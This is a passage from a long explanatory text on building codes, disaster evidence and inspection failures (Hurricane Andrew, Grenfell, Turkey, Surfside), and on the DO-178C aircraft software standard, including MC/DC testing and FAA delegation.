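The slowdown followed the extension of the deal, which fits the critics' account. It might also have happened because the 2012 edition already included the cheap improvements. Substantial improvements were still available, however, since ICC expects houses built to the 2021 edition to be 8 to 14 percent more efficient than those built to the 2018 edition. Government officials have the final vote, and the 2021 edition included dozens of changes that energy-efficiency groups had proposed. The guaranteed seats seem to have helped the builders resist change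 without giving them a veto.

NAHB said the agreement gave builders "a reasonable voice." The International Code Council denied that builders had disproportionate control. It pointed out that its board of government officials approves every nominee and that it publishes committee members' names. It also disclosed similar agreements with other groups. The pool and spa industry nominates a third of the committee for the swimming pool code, and the American Gas Association proposes half the committee for the fuel gas code. Fire chiefs and state fire marshals have guaranteed seats on other committees.

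These agreements show that the builders' deal was less unusual than the word "secret" suggests, but also how often ICC shares control of a committee with the industry it covers. ICC promised the builders at least one-third of the seats, which is the most that ASME thinks any interest should normally have on a safety committee. When the House leaders asked whether ICC had studied how the makeup of its committees affected the energy code, ICC said it had made no specific analysis.

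Industries also use the process to get rules that increase their sales. Dick (2026), in *Local-level Regulatory Activity Accelerates*, reports that the National Glass Association, working with architects and an aluminum trade group, proposed that the 2027 building code guarantee daylight in classrooms. The proposals passed at committee hearings in April 2026. They would benefit window makers and may well benefit students too.

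By early 2021 ICC was considering whether to develop its energy rules as a standard instead of a code. Its appeals board had suggested the change after opponents filed four appeals over the 2021 edition. A balanced committee would debate changes over a longer period, under rules to keep any one interest from dominating. The agreement with NAHB promises builders only one seat on a standards committee, so they would apparently lose most of their guaranteed seats. But the House leaders worried that government officials would lose their final vote, which had been the main check on the builders. ICC replied that officials would still take part as committee members.

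## Building codes: permits, inspections and measured effect on losses

Once a state adopts a building code, local building departments enforce it. They do this mainly by requiring builders to stop at several points until an official has approved the work so far.

### Where the work has to stop

In hurricane-prone areas, builders tie the roof to the walls with metal straps. A strap is cheap, but it does little if a carpenter leaves out the nails, and nobody can see the strap once the ceiling is up.

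The builder must submit drawings before starting work. A plans examiner checks that they show straps of the right kind in the right places, and if the rest of the design also meets the code, the building department issues a permit. Departments range from one person to hundreds of employees, according to an International Code Council textbook, so in a small town the examiner may also be the inspector.

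The inspector then visits at set stages to check work before the next trade hides it, such as foundation steel before the concrete is poured, and straps, wires and pipes before the wallboard goes up. The inspectors of the Brockton boiler had no such chance to see inside its seam. The builder must leave the work exposed until it has been inspected. Under the *Concealed work* provision in Snohomish County, Washington, the fire marshal can order a builder who covered an installation too early to expose it again, and the county does not pay for the damage.

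The department issues a certificate of occupancy after the last inspection, and nobody may move in without it. A builder who fails at any stage keeps paying interest and wages with nothing to sell, which is often a stronger incentive to comply than a fine. Britain's boiler insurers could not put this pressure on their customers in 1870, because the boiler was already running when the engineer arrived.

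Permits and inspections depend on staff. The International Code Council warns governments in the *2021 International Building Code* that the code "cannot be effective without adequate provisions for its administration and enforcement." A violation remains illegal even if the building passes inspection, but after the department issues the certificate of occupancy, it rarely has a reason to return and look for violations.

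### Triangle, Long Beach and Andrew

On March 25, 1911, a fire at the Triangle Waist Company, on the top three floors of a ten-story building in Manhattan, killed 146 workers. One of the two stairway doors on the ninth floor was locked, the only outside fire escape collapsed, and the fire department's ladders reached only about the sixth floor. Ways to prevent such a disaster were already known. New England mill owners had been fitting automatic sprinklers since the 1880s to satisfy their insurers, and New York law already prohibited locking factory doors during working hours. A jury acquitted the owners because it was not convinced they knew the door was locked.

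New York set up a commission of inquiry within months. In 1912 legislators required fire drills in larger factories, and sprinklers where many people worked high above the street. In 1913 they required at least two exits from every floor and limited the number of workers to what the stairs could handle. Inspectors can enforce rules about permanent features like exits and stairs more easily than a ban on locking doors, which a foreman can break once the inspector leaves.

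The Long Beach earthquake of March 10, 1933, killed about 120 people and destroyed about 70 schools. It struck just before six in the evening, when the classrooms were empty. Engineers had already seen brick walls with weak mortar and no steel shake apart in the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. The model building code for the western states had included earthquake rules since 1927, but only in an optional appendix.

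California passed the Field Act one month after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake. State engineers had to approve the plans of every new public school, and an inspector independent of the contractor had to watch the construction. The designers, the inspector and the contractor each had to swear that the work matched the approved plans. No school built under the act has since collapsed in an earthquake. Inspection probably helped, but the act also led to better designs, and the two effects are hard to separate because no comparable schools were built to the same plans without the inspector.

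South Florida already had a building code with wind rules when Hurricane Andrew hit on August 24, 1992. In the law-review article *Emergency Decisionmaking During the State of Florida's Response to Hurricane Andrew*, Maher (1993) reports that the storm destroyed 28,066 homes. He cites a Miami Herald investigation that found houses built since 1980 were 68 percent more likely to be uninhabitable afterward than older ones. Engineers working for an insurer examined 121 houses in areas with estimated sustained winds below 120 miles per hour and traced damage to code violations in 70 percent of them.

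A county grand jury blamed both the code and the people enforcing it. It attributed about 85 percent of the property destruction to roofing materials and how builders had assembled roofs. The board overseeing the code had recommended approval of particle board, stapled roofing and lighter roofing felt, and the jury thought the construction industry had too much influence over the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoddy Housing Poses New Woes for Floridians* reported that a building inspector and 24 developers, contractors and homeowners had faced indictment in 1987 over payoffs. Elaine Gordon, a state legislator, said in the same article that enforcement was the real problem and that she did not expect a stricter code.

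South Florida had a new building code by 1994. Miami-Dade County says its greatest success in reducing damage has been requiring all structures to have protection from windborne debris, such as shutters. A broken window lets in wind that pushes the roof up from below. The statewide code followed in 2002, according to NAHB, almost ten years after the storm. California had acted in a month, but only on one type of publicly owned building, while Florida had to replace local codes across the state and impose the cost on private buyers. Even then, the Miami Herald (2002) found that Broward County, just north of Miami-Dade, had no way to enforce the new rule that homes withstand gusts of 140 miles per hour.

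### What Florida's code did to losses

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used insurance records from 2001 to 2010 to compare Florida homes built before and after the statewide code. The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, which describes an earlier draft, reports that the data included 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion, from a source covering about one in eight homes in the state. The researchers adjusted for how hard and how long the wind blew in 18 storms.

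*Building for Disaster*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that homes built to the code had 53 percent less damage. They were also less likely to produce a claim, and counting both effects, the reduction was 72 percent. If the 53 percent applies only to homes with a claim, homes built to the code must have produced about 40 percent fewer claims, since 0.47 × 0.60 is about 0.28.

In the draft, the code added $1.66 per square foot to the cost of a new home, or $3,254 for one of average size, and saved $10,093 in damage over the ten years, or $3.10 for every dollar spent. In the published article, the savings are $6 for every dollar and the payback period is about eight years. Both results depend heavily on the decade studied. Seven hurricanes made landfall in Florida between 2001 and 2010, all of them by October 2005, and the next did not arrive until September 2016, so someone who bought a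 new house in 2006 waited ten years for the code to start paying off.

Comparing newer homes with older ones can also overstate the code's effect, because the homes differ in other ways. A house built in 2003 had a nearly new roof when the 2004 storms hit. The older group included poorly inspected houses from the 1980s, so part of the improvement may have come from builders starting to do what the previous code already required.

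Wolf and Takeuchi's *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?* (2026) compares homes of almost the same age, using data on more than a million homes in eight counties. They identified roofs damaged by Hurricane Irma in September 2017 from repair permits and from blue tarpaulins visible in drone and satellite images. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change in damage between homes finished just before the code took effect and homes finished just after. Roof aging would make damage change gradually with the year of construction, so a sudden change is more likely to be due to the code.

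In the counties that had used an older regional code, Hurricane Irma damaged 6.8 percent of the homes built in 1999–2001 and 4.0 percent of those built in 2002–2005, an unadjusted drop of 41 percent. The drop at the date the new code took effect was smaller, about 22 percent, according to Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026).

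The university also reports that damage was 27 percent less severe when it did occur, but that figure is probably the fall in total damaged roof area. According to the study's appendix, the calculation includes all 47,224 homes in the Lee County sample, most of them undamaged. The 27 percent already reflects the homes that escaped damage, so combining it with the 22 percent would count them twice.

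This figure is far below 72 percent because tarpaulins measure roof area rather than money and don't show broken windows or soaked interiors, and because Irma was a single storm. But the narrower comparison is the better guide to what the code itself changed, and a fall of a fifth to a quarter is still substantial for a rule that cost owners about $4,930 on average. Later editions achieved less. The 2004 edition was followed by a further drop of 1.6 percentage points in the share of homes damaged, but Wolf and Takeuchi found no clear effect from the 2007 and 2010 editions.

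Good local administration of a statewide building code reduced wind losses by 15 to 25 percent beyond the effect of the code itself, according to *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017). Every community in the study had the same state code, and a grading system scored each one on its codes and on how well it enforced them.

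### Required and voluntary fire protection

The Florida studies cannot show how many builders would have used the same straps and shutters if the code had not required them. California's wildfire rules provide better evidence about voluntary use, because neighboring states left the same measures to the owner.

After a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, California began to require fire-resistant roofs on new homes in hazardous areas. The rule took effect in 1995 and became stricter in 1997. To earn the top grade, a roofing material must withstand a burning brand a foot square for 90 minutes in a strong wind. In 2008 the state added rules for siding, windows, decks and the mesh over vents. Arizona, Colorado, Oregon and Washington did not require such measures, though owners there could get advice on them from programs like Firewise USA.

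For their 2021 paper *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower collected records on 55,408 single-family homes inside the boundaries of 112 wildfires in five states between 2003 and 2020. The fires destroyed 39 percent of the homes. A fire can burn one end of a valley and leave the other untouched, so they compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire.

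Where California's rules applied automatically, homes built in 1998–2007 were about 11 percentage points less likely to burn down than older ones, and homes built from 2008 onward were about 16 points less likely. In places without a code, newer homes did only slightly better than older ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. Subtracting that small improvement leaves an effect of 13.1 points. Because roofing products and advice had improved everywhere, the legal requirement is the most likely explanation.

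Some owners would have protected their homes anyway. From state inspections of burned and surviving homes, Baylis and Boomhower estimated this share at about one-third. The code therefore changed only the other two-thirds, and for those homes the protection must have been worth more than the average suggests:

13.1 ÷ (1 - 0.33) ≈ 19.5 percentage points

A law that requires a known practice can reduce risk only among people who don't already follow it. By the same calculation, if 90 percent of owners had already taken these measures, the law would have reduced the average risk by only about 2 points.

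Without a code, owners also have little reason to reduce the risk to the house next door. An older house less than 10 meters away raised a home's risk of destruction by 2 to 3 percentage points, while one built to the code added almost nothing.

The rule is worth its cost only where the fire risk is high enough. Compliance adds about $15,660 to the cost of a new home. Losing a home costs about $978,000, including its contents, temporary housing and debris removal. When a fire reaches the house, the rule lowers the chance of losing it by 19.5 percentage points, which saves about $191,000 on average. Baylis and Boomhower assumed that the protection lasts 40 years and discounted future savings by 5 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the rule pays for itself if the annual chance of a serious fire is above about 0.45 percent, or 0.27 percent for a house with four close neighbors.

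The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), reaches the same broad conclusion about homes and their neighbors. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) finds that homes built to California's code sell for a premium roughly equal to the cost of a basic set of protections, so buyers may value the added protection. Other states have been slow to adopt wildfire codes. Arizona, New Mexico, Idaho and Wyoming have no statewide code, according to Headwaters Economics' *Tracking western states diverse approaches to wildfire building codes*.

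### Sprinklers: in the model code, out of the law

Since its 2009 edition, the US model code for houses has required fire sprinklers in new homes. Most states deleted the requirement when they adopted the code, and many legislatures barred their cities from imposing it. California and Maryland are the main states that kept it.

Home sprinklers were an old technology, and the evidence for them was fairly good. Fire statistics show that the death rate per reported fire is 80 to 90 percent lower in homes with sprinklers, although those homes also tend to be newer and have better smoke alarms. Sprinklers cost about $1.35 per square foot in 2013, less than complying with Florida's wind rules. Home builders argued that the expense would price out buyers and that smoke alarms already provided most of the protection. They had lost the final vote on the model code, which only government officials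 cast, but they could oppose the sprinkler requirement again in every state legislature.

Home fires kill more than 2,000 Americans in a typical year, and investigators can usually determine how each one started. Yet these fires have created far less pressure for stronger building codes than Hurricane Andrew did. They kill a few people at a time in different towns, whereas Andrew alone put 11 insurance companies out of business.

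### Turkey's amnesties

On February 6, 2023, two earthquakes in southern Turkey killed more than 53,000 people in the country. Turkey had issued a modern earthquake code in 1998 and updated it in 2007 and 2018. Its engineers knew how to design a concrete frame that bends without collapsing, and the law required them to do so.

Inspection was the weak part of Turkey's system. After an earthquake near Istanbul in 1999, the government made private firms responsible for supervising construction, at first in only some provinces. Until 2019 the builder could in practice choose the firm that checked the work, so a strict firm risked losing its next job. Officials then began to assign the firms by lottery, but most of the buildings standing in 2023 predated the change.

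Turkish governments also repeatedly granted amnesties for illegal construction. Under the one that began in 2018, an owner could register an unlawful building by paying a fee and declaring its details. No engineer had to examine the building, and the owner took responsibility for its strength. Istanbul's chamber of city planners estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the earthquake zone had received amnesties. Such amnesties in effect allow occupancy without inspection, and they give builders a reason to skip permits and wait for the next amnesty.

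Nobody knows how many of the deaths came from amnestied buildings. Many of the collapsed buildings were older than the 1998 code, and in some places the ground shook harder than the code had assumed. But some nearly new apartment blocks also collapsed, and that can't be blamed on old rules.

### Grenfell: the wrong certificate

A building inspector can measure a stud or count nails, but cannot burn a wall to test it. Everyone on a building site relies on laboratory tests and manufacturers' certificates to know how a wall will burn.

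On June 14, 2017, a fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. A recent renovation had covered the tower in panels made of two thin aluminum sheets with polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between them. English law required outside walls to adequately resist the spread of fire but did not prescribe a material. The tower's walls did not meet this requirement, but the local council's inspectors had issued a completion certificate in 2016.

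Arconic made the panels in France. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes two tests that a French laboratory ran for the company in December 2004. The laboratory tested the panel riveted flat to a frame and then folded into a "cassette" that hangs on hidden rails, which was the form used on Grenfell Tower. The riveted panel did tolerably well, but the cassette burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test.

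Arconic did not give the cassette test result to the British body that certified the product in 2008. In July 2006 its UK sales representative, Colin Southgate, had warned senior colleagues by email that the company had given customers certificates for products they were not buying, to see whether that would satisfy them. In April 2014 Arconic sent the 2008 certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell, who passed it to the main contractor and the architects. Neither the contractors nor the architects had seen the bad test result.

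Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, manipulated a test more directly. For a large-scale trial in 2014 it added fire-resistant boards to the test wall, and its marketing then described the wall without them. (A developer who submitted one version of an AI model for testing and released another would create much the same problem.)

Stamps on the steel itself had protected boilers against this kind of substitution since 1914. At Grenfell, only a product name connected the certificate to the panel, and the company that needed a good result had chosen what to send to the laboratory and what to tell the certifier.

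### Buildings that came before the code

A new building code normally applies to new buildings. People lawfully using an older building may continue to do so, usually until it undergoes a major alteration or a change of use. Parliament faced the same difficulty with boilers in 1817.

Cost is the best argument for the exemption. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that replacing the roof and outside walls of an existing California home costs $62,760, four times the added cost of building a new home to the code. By the arithmetic above, a house with no close neighbors would need a yearly fire risk of about 1.8 percent to justify that expense, and only a few places in the state are that dangerous. Owners can also fairly say that they obeyed the law when they built. They are also easier to organize as voters than the future buyers of unbuilt houses.

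Because existing homes are exempt, a new code reduces a state's total losses slowly. If builders add 1 percent to the state's housing each year and nobody demolishes anything, the code covers only a sixth of the homes after 20 years. Even if it cuts losses in those homes by 72 percent, the state's total losses fall by about 12 percent.

Replacing worn-out parts brings older homes closer to current code a little faster. California's roofing rule applies to any owner in a regulated area who replaces more than half a roof within a year. Homes built before about 1980 survived fires somewhat better than those built just before the rule, perhaps because more of them had already had a new roof. Baylis and Boomhower infer that roofs are replaced every 30 to 40 years. Walls and foundations last much longer, and local officials did little to enforce the rules on existing homes.

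Legislators sometimes make owners fix old buildings. New York applied a milder form of its 1913 exit rules to existing factories. Los Angeles banned new unreinforced brick buildings after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, but did not order owners to strengthen existing ones until 1981. The Field Act's original requirements did not cover California's older schools, some of which stayed in use into the 1970s.

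Miami-Dade County requires the owners of many buildings to have the structure and wiring inspected at 40 years and every ten years after that. The county did not always comply itself. In August 2014 the City of Miami posted a violation notice on the county courthouse, which lacked the required recertification (Miami-Dade County Office of the Inspector General, *Review of the Dade County Courthouse and the 40/50 Year Recertification Requirement*, 2016).

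In June 2021 Champlain Towers South, a 40-year-old condominium building in the nearby town of Surfside, collapsed during its recertification, killing 98 people. An engineer had reported serious damage to its concrete in 2018. Multi-Housing News' *Champlain Towers Panel Urges Building Safety Reforms* reports that a grand jury looked into the division responsible for buildings that are unsafe or fail reinspection. The division had one inspector in 2020. The jury wanted engineers to be required to tell the local building official within 24 hours of finding a building unsafe.

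## DO-178C: approving aircraft software by the way it was made

A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure will almost certainly hold the working pressure too, at least until the metal wears. Software can't be tested this way. A program that gives the right output at 30,000 and 31,000 feet may give a wrong one at 30,001, so passing a hard test proves little about easier ones. To measure how often a program fails, someone has to run it on realistic inputs and count the failures, which would take hundreds of thousands of years for the software that keeps an airliner in the air.

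### Three billion hours

Regulators regard a failure that could destroy an airliner as rare enough if its probability is about one in a billion per hour of flight. Suppose that a program fails at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(-λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program with that rate would complete it only 5 percent of the time:

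e^(-λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the test time T is about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running continuously would need about 340 years. If the program fails during the test, the engineers must correct it and start again, because the corrected version is a new program.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. The two NASA engineers calculated that a single computer meeting this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. They also designed a test that would pass 95 percent of good programs and reject nearly all programs ten times worse. The test would take 342 years with 10,000 computers.

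They then checked whether testers could show faster that a program meets the target. One idea was to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers fix bugs, and project the trend. In an earlier NASA experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1 percent after its sixth. On that trend, it would reach the target after 23 corrections, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

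Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people who misunderstand a problem often misunderstand it in the same way. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that three very reliable versions fail independently would take as long as testing one of them properly.

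Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a much less demanding target or stop trying to prove by experiment that they had met it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that one-in-a-billion requirements prompted their paper on the problem in 1990. Aviation regulators kept the target but gave up on measuring whether software met it. Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that random testing can establish failure rates down to about one in 10,000. For lower rates, software standards concentrate on whether the program is correct, meaning that it does what its written requirements call for.

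### Steam engines and software

Leveson compared programs with early boilers in her 1992 essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. She thought computers were improving faster than the methods for writing software, just as steam engines had improved faster than boilers. Programmers were adopting safety techniques that nobody had properly tested, much as engineers had fitted safety valves and fusible plugs before they understood why boilers burst. When something went wrong, people blamed the fireman or the pilot more readily than the designer.

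Her comparison works well for the early years of both technologies but less well for what came next. Once the Franklin Institute had explained the causes of boiler explosions, inspectors could check physical properties such as plate thickness. Software research has produced no single measurement of that kind.

Leveson also warned that a badly written standard could have no effect or even increase the risk. One that required a particular method would soon be out of date, and manufacturers might feel no duty to do more than it required. Companies that stood to gain from a technique sometimes dominated the drafting. She preferred standards that set general criteria for an acceptable method and left the choice to competent engineers.

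DO-178B, the edition of the aircraft software standard RTCA published that December, came fairly close to this by listing objectives and mostly letting developers decide how to meet them. But it did not resolve her complaint that authorities were requiring techniques without evidence that they worked.

### A standard without a disaster

Airliners first used software in the 1970s. According to Watrous (2005), in *Software Specs*, it was clear by the end of that decade that regulators needed guidance on how to judge it that the industry would accept. RTCA, where Watrous was president, set up a committee to write this guidance. Neither Watrous nor the FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics Document RTCA/DO-178A* (1986) mentions an accident. The FAA document gives only the growing use of microcomputers as background.

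Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that no crash in passenger service had by then been attributed to a software error. If he is right, no such crash prompted the standard, which RTCA first published in 1982. Brockton, Long Beach and Hurricane Andrew all came before the rules they are known for, but aircraft makers and regulators acted before a disaster. They probably did so because manufacturers could not sell an airliner without FAA approval, and the FAA had no agreed way to decide whether to approve the software.

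| Edition | Published | Grades of software | FAA recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | January 1982 | Critical, essential, non-essential | September 1982 |
| DO-178A | March 1985 | Levels 1 to 3 | August 1986 |
| DO-178B | December 1992 | Levels A to E | January 1993 |
| DO-178C | December 2011 | Levels A to E | July 2013 |

By 2013 the FAA had found gaps and ambiguities in DO-178B that could lead companies to miss some of its objectives. The FAA had dealt with them by writing "issue papers" for individual projects, according to its *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had begun a revision in March 2005 and expected to finish in 2008. They finished in December 2011, and the FAA took another 19 months to recognize the new version, DO-178C.

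DO-178C keeps most of the earlier text and puts most of its new material in supplements on newer ways of writing and checking programs. These include formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The drafters meant to modernize the standard without making it harder to satisfy. Rushby cites a historical trend of flight software doubling in size every two years, which would mean it grew several hundredfold between the two editions.

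The rules are less strict for old software than for old boilers. A company can put software that the FAA approved under the 1982 edition into a new aircraft if the software has a good service record and its original grade was high enough.

### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

The current FAA circular recognizing DO-178C, AC 20-115D, "is not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation," but a company that chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects.

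The binding rule for large airliners is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires that more severe failures be less likely. A catastrophic failure, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. DO-178C provides a way to argue that a program is good enough for an aircraft that has to meet this rule, since the rule does not specify how to write one.

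In *Explicate '78*, Holloway (2015) describes compliance with DO-178B as the primary route to approval for about two decades. An alternative has to satisfy the "intent" of each objective it replaces, and Rushby notes that the standard mostly leaves this intent unstated. For example, some companies used formal methods on flight software, hoping to do less testing, but had trouble getting credit for their proofs, partly because many passages of DO-178B specifically called for a "test."

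Following the standard is also convenient. European regulators recognize the same text under another number, so a company can use the same evidence in both markets. A company that has already satisfied the FAA can reuse much of its process, and AC 20-115D lets established developers keep using DO-178B on new projects under certain conditions. A better method would have to save a great deal of money to justify the work of persuading both regulators to accept it.

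### From a hazard to a level

Before anyone writes a program that moves fuel between an airliner's tanks, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if the program stopped working, did the wrong thing or acted when it should not. The last two are often worse than stopping. The engineers put each failure into one of five categories, from catastrophic to no effect, and change the design if they can make the result less serious. The worst failure that remains determines the program's level.

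The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation that Rushby repeats. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes to prevent. For none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability below about:

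1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in a billion per hour

Production runs now reach into the thousands, and aircraft fly more hours than this assumes. The same reasoning would give a stricter target today, but regulators have kept the old one.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target probability per hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 | 71 |
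| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Less strict | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

No calculation connects the failure probabilities to the objectives. Under DO-178B, a Level A program had to be a hundred times less likely to fail than a Level B program, but its developers had to meet only one more objective, a stricter kind of testing. Rushby asks how that objective could reduce the chance of failure a hundredfold, and neither he nor the standard gives measurements showing that it does.

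### The paper trail

Suppose the fuel program is Level A. The developer first sends the FAA a plan that describes the software, its level and how the team will meet each objective. Engineers then turn the aircraft's needs, such as keeping the engines supplied and the wings balanced, into detailed software requirements. They base the design on those requirements and write the code from the design.

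At every step they record which item came from which. An auditor can start from one requirement and follow it to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check them. The auditor can also work backward. A requirement with no test is a gap, and code with no requirement is something that nobody asked for, which the team has to explain or remove. (Programs that learn from examples fit this scheme badly, because nobody writes down their behavior in such detail.)

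For some objectives, DO-178C requires independence, meaning that the person who checks the work cannot be the person who did it. This applies to 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, 18 at Level B and 5 at Level C. Developers also have to test the finished machine code, since the compiler that produces it from the programmers' source code may introduce errors.

The developer keeps strict records of every version to connect all this evidence to one exact program, much as the mill's stamp connected a test result to one boiler plate. When the work is complete, the developer summarizes it for the FAA, which can ask to see any of the records.

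The FAA does not certify a program by itself, only a complete aircraft or engine. Many dangerous situations come from interactions between systems that seem separate. Rushby mentions an aircraft that retracted its lift-increasing wing surfaces during takeoff because of false signals about the thrust reversers, which slow it after landing. Someone checking either system alone could have missed the problem.

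### Testing (A and B) or C

The extra testing at Level A is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false question, and a decision combines several conditions. Suppose the fuel program must open a valve if the tanks are unbalanced (A) and the pump is working (B), or if the pilot presses an override button (C). The decision is (A and B) or C, the same expression as in TU Delft's *Another MC/DC example*.

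Three conditions have eight possible combinations. MC/DC requires enough tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Test | A: unbalanced | B: pump working | C: override | Valve should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
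| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tests 110 and 010 differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result. Tests 110 and 100 show the same for B, and tests 010 and 011 show it for C.

At Level B, the tests only have to make the whole decision true once and false once, so 110 and 010 would be enough. If the programmer had forgotten the override button, the program would still pass both tests. It would fail test 011, in which the pilot presses the button, because the valve would stay shut.

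Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) reduces the number of tests more as a decision includes more conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough. The method is simplest when each condition appears only once in a decision. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) cites an analysis of avionics software in which this was true of all but 70 of 20,256 decisions. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical.

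These four tests can still miss a plausible mistake, such as a programmer misplacing the parentheses and writing B and (A or C). The faulty code gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests satisfy MC/DC for that code, so a coverage tool would report nothing wrong. But the override works only when the pump does, and a pilot might need it most when the pump has failed. Replacing 011 with 101 would expose this mistake, but the new set would miss the similar mistake A and (B or C).

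MC/DC is therefore a demanding check but not a proof. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite an industry survey in which many respondents called it difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attributed some of the difficulty to a shortage of information. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins tried to provide that information in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001).

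Rushby sees two further benefits in the objective. Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. If the requirements are vague, the tests will leave parts of the code unexercised, so the team has to write more detailed requirements. Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test can reach. A company that proposed a different kind of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing, so he wants the standard to explain the purpose of each objective.

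### Who checks the checkers

The FAA does not have enough engineers to read all this evidence. Unlike European authorities, it does not charge applicants for certification work. It relies heavily on designated engineering representatives, whom the companies employ and the FAA approves. They review a project in stages, normally covering the plans, development, testing and final result. The FAA wrote in 2013 that its own involvement would be at its discretion.

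Rushby acknowledged that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse," but an employee may understand a system better than any visitor, and the arrangement provides far more people to do the work. He was more worried that companies were outsourcing software work to countries without an established aviation safety culture, where the representatives were outside consultants who might lack that inside knowledge.

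Boiler inspectors work for private companies too, but usually for insurers, which may have to pay for the damage if an inspector misses a crack and the boiler explodes. An aircraft maker also loses money after a crash, but its managers face the cost of a delayed approval sooner.

In 2009 Boeing began operating under a broader form of delegation. The FAA authorized a unit within the company to act on its behalf, and Boeing chose the unit's members, subject to FAA oversight. The members were still supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for Boeing.

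### How good is the evidence?

The best argument for DO-178B is that airliners full of software have been extraordinarily safe. Warning systems that depend on software have also largely eliminated crashes in which crews fly sound aircraft into hillsides they cannot see. Such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths.

A good safety record does not show how much the standard contributed to it. Aircraft makers also have decades of experience, change their designs slowly and test them heavily, and investigators study every serious accident. Since nearly every company follows DO-178B or its successor, there is no comparable group of airliners developed without either. Developers do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about errors mainly when something goes wrong in flight.

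In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its data units had sent false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and the flight control software could not handle the timing of those readings. Everyone survived, but this was a serious failure for software that should have been nearly perfect.

Rushby offers a way to think about what the standard achieves. A program can fail only if it contains a flaw, so:

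chance of failure = chance of a flaw × chance that a flawed program fails

More objectives can reduce the first factor even though they do not measure the second. Judging from incidents, he suggests that recent flight software may have a failure rate of about one in 10 million per hour, or worse. Extensive testing of whole aircraft might keep the second factor below one in 1,000, in which case DO-178B would only have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about one in 10,000. He acknowledges that this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the standard may deserve much less credit than the one-in-a-billion target implies.

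The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers adopt the practices that the best of them already used, but called these practices "no silver bullet." It also recommended that anyone who called a system dependable state exactly what they were claiming. It counted a system as dependable only if the system did what its designers intended, without harmful effects, in the setting where people would use it. A file showing that a developer met all 66 objectives is useful evidence for such a claim, but someone still has to explain why that evidence is enough.

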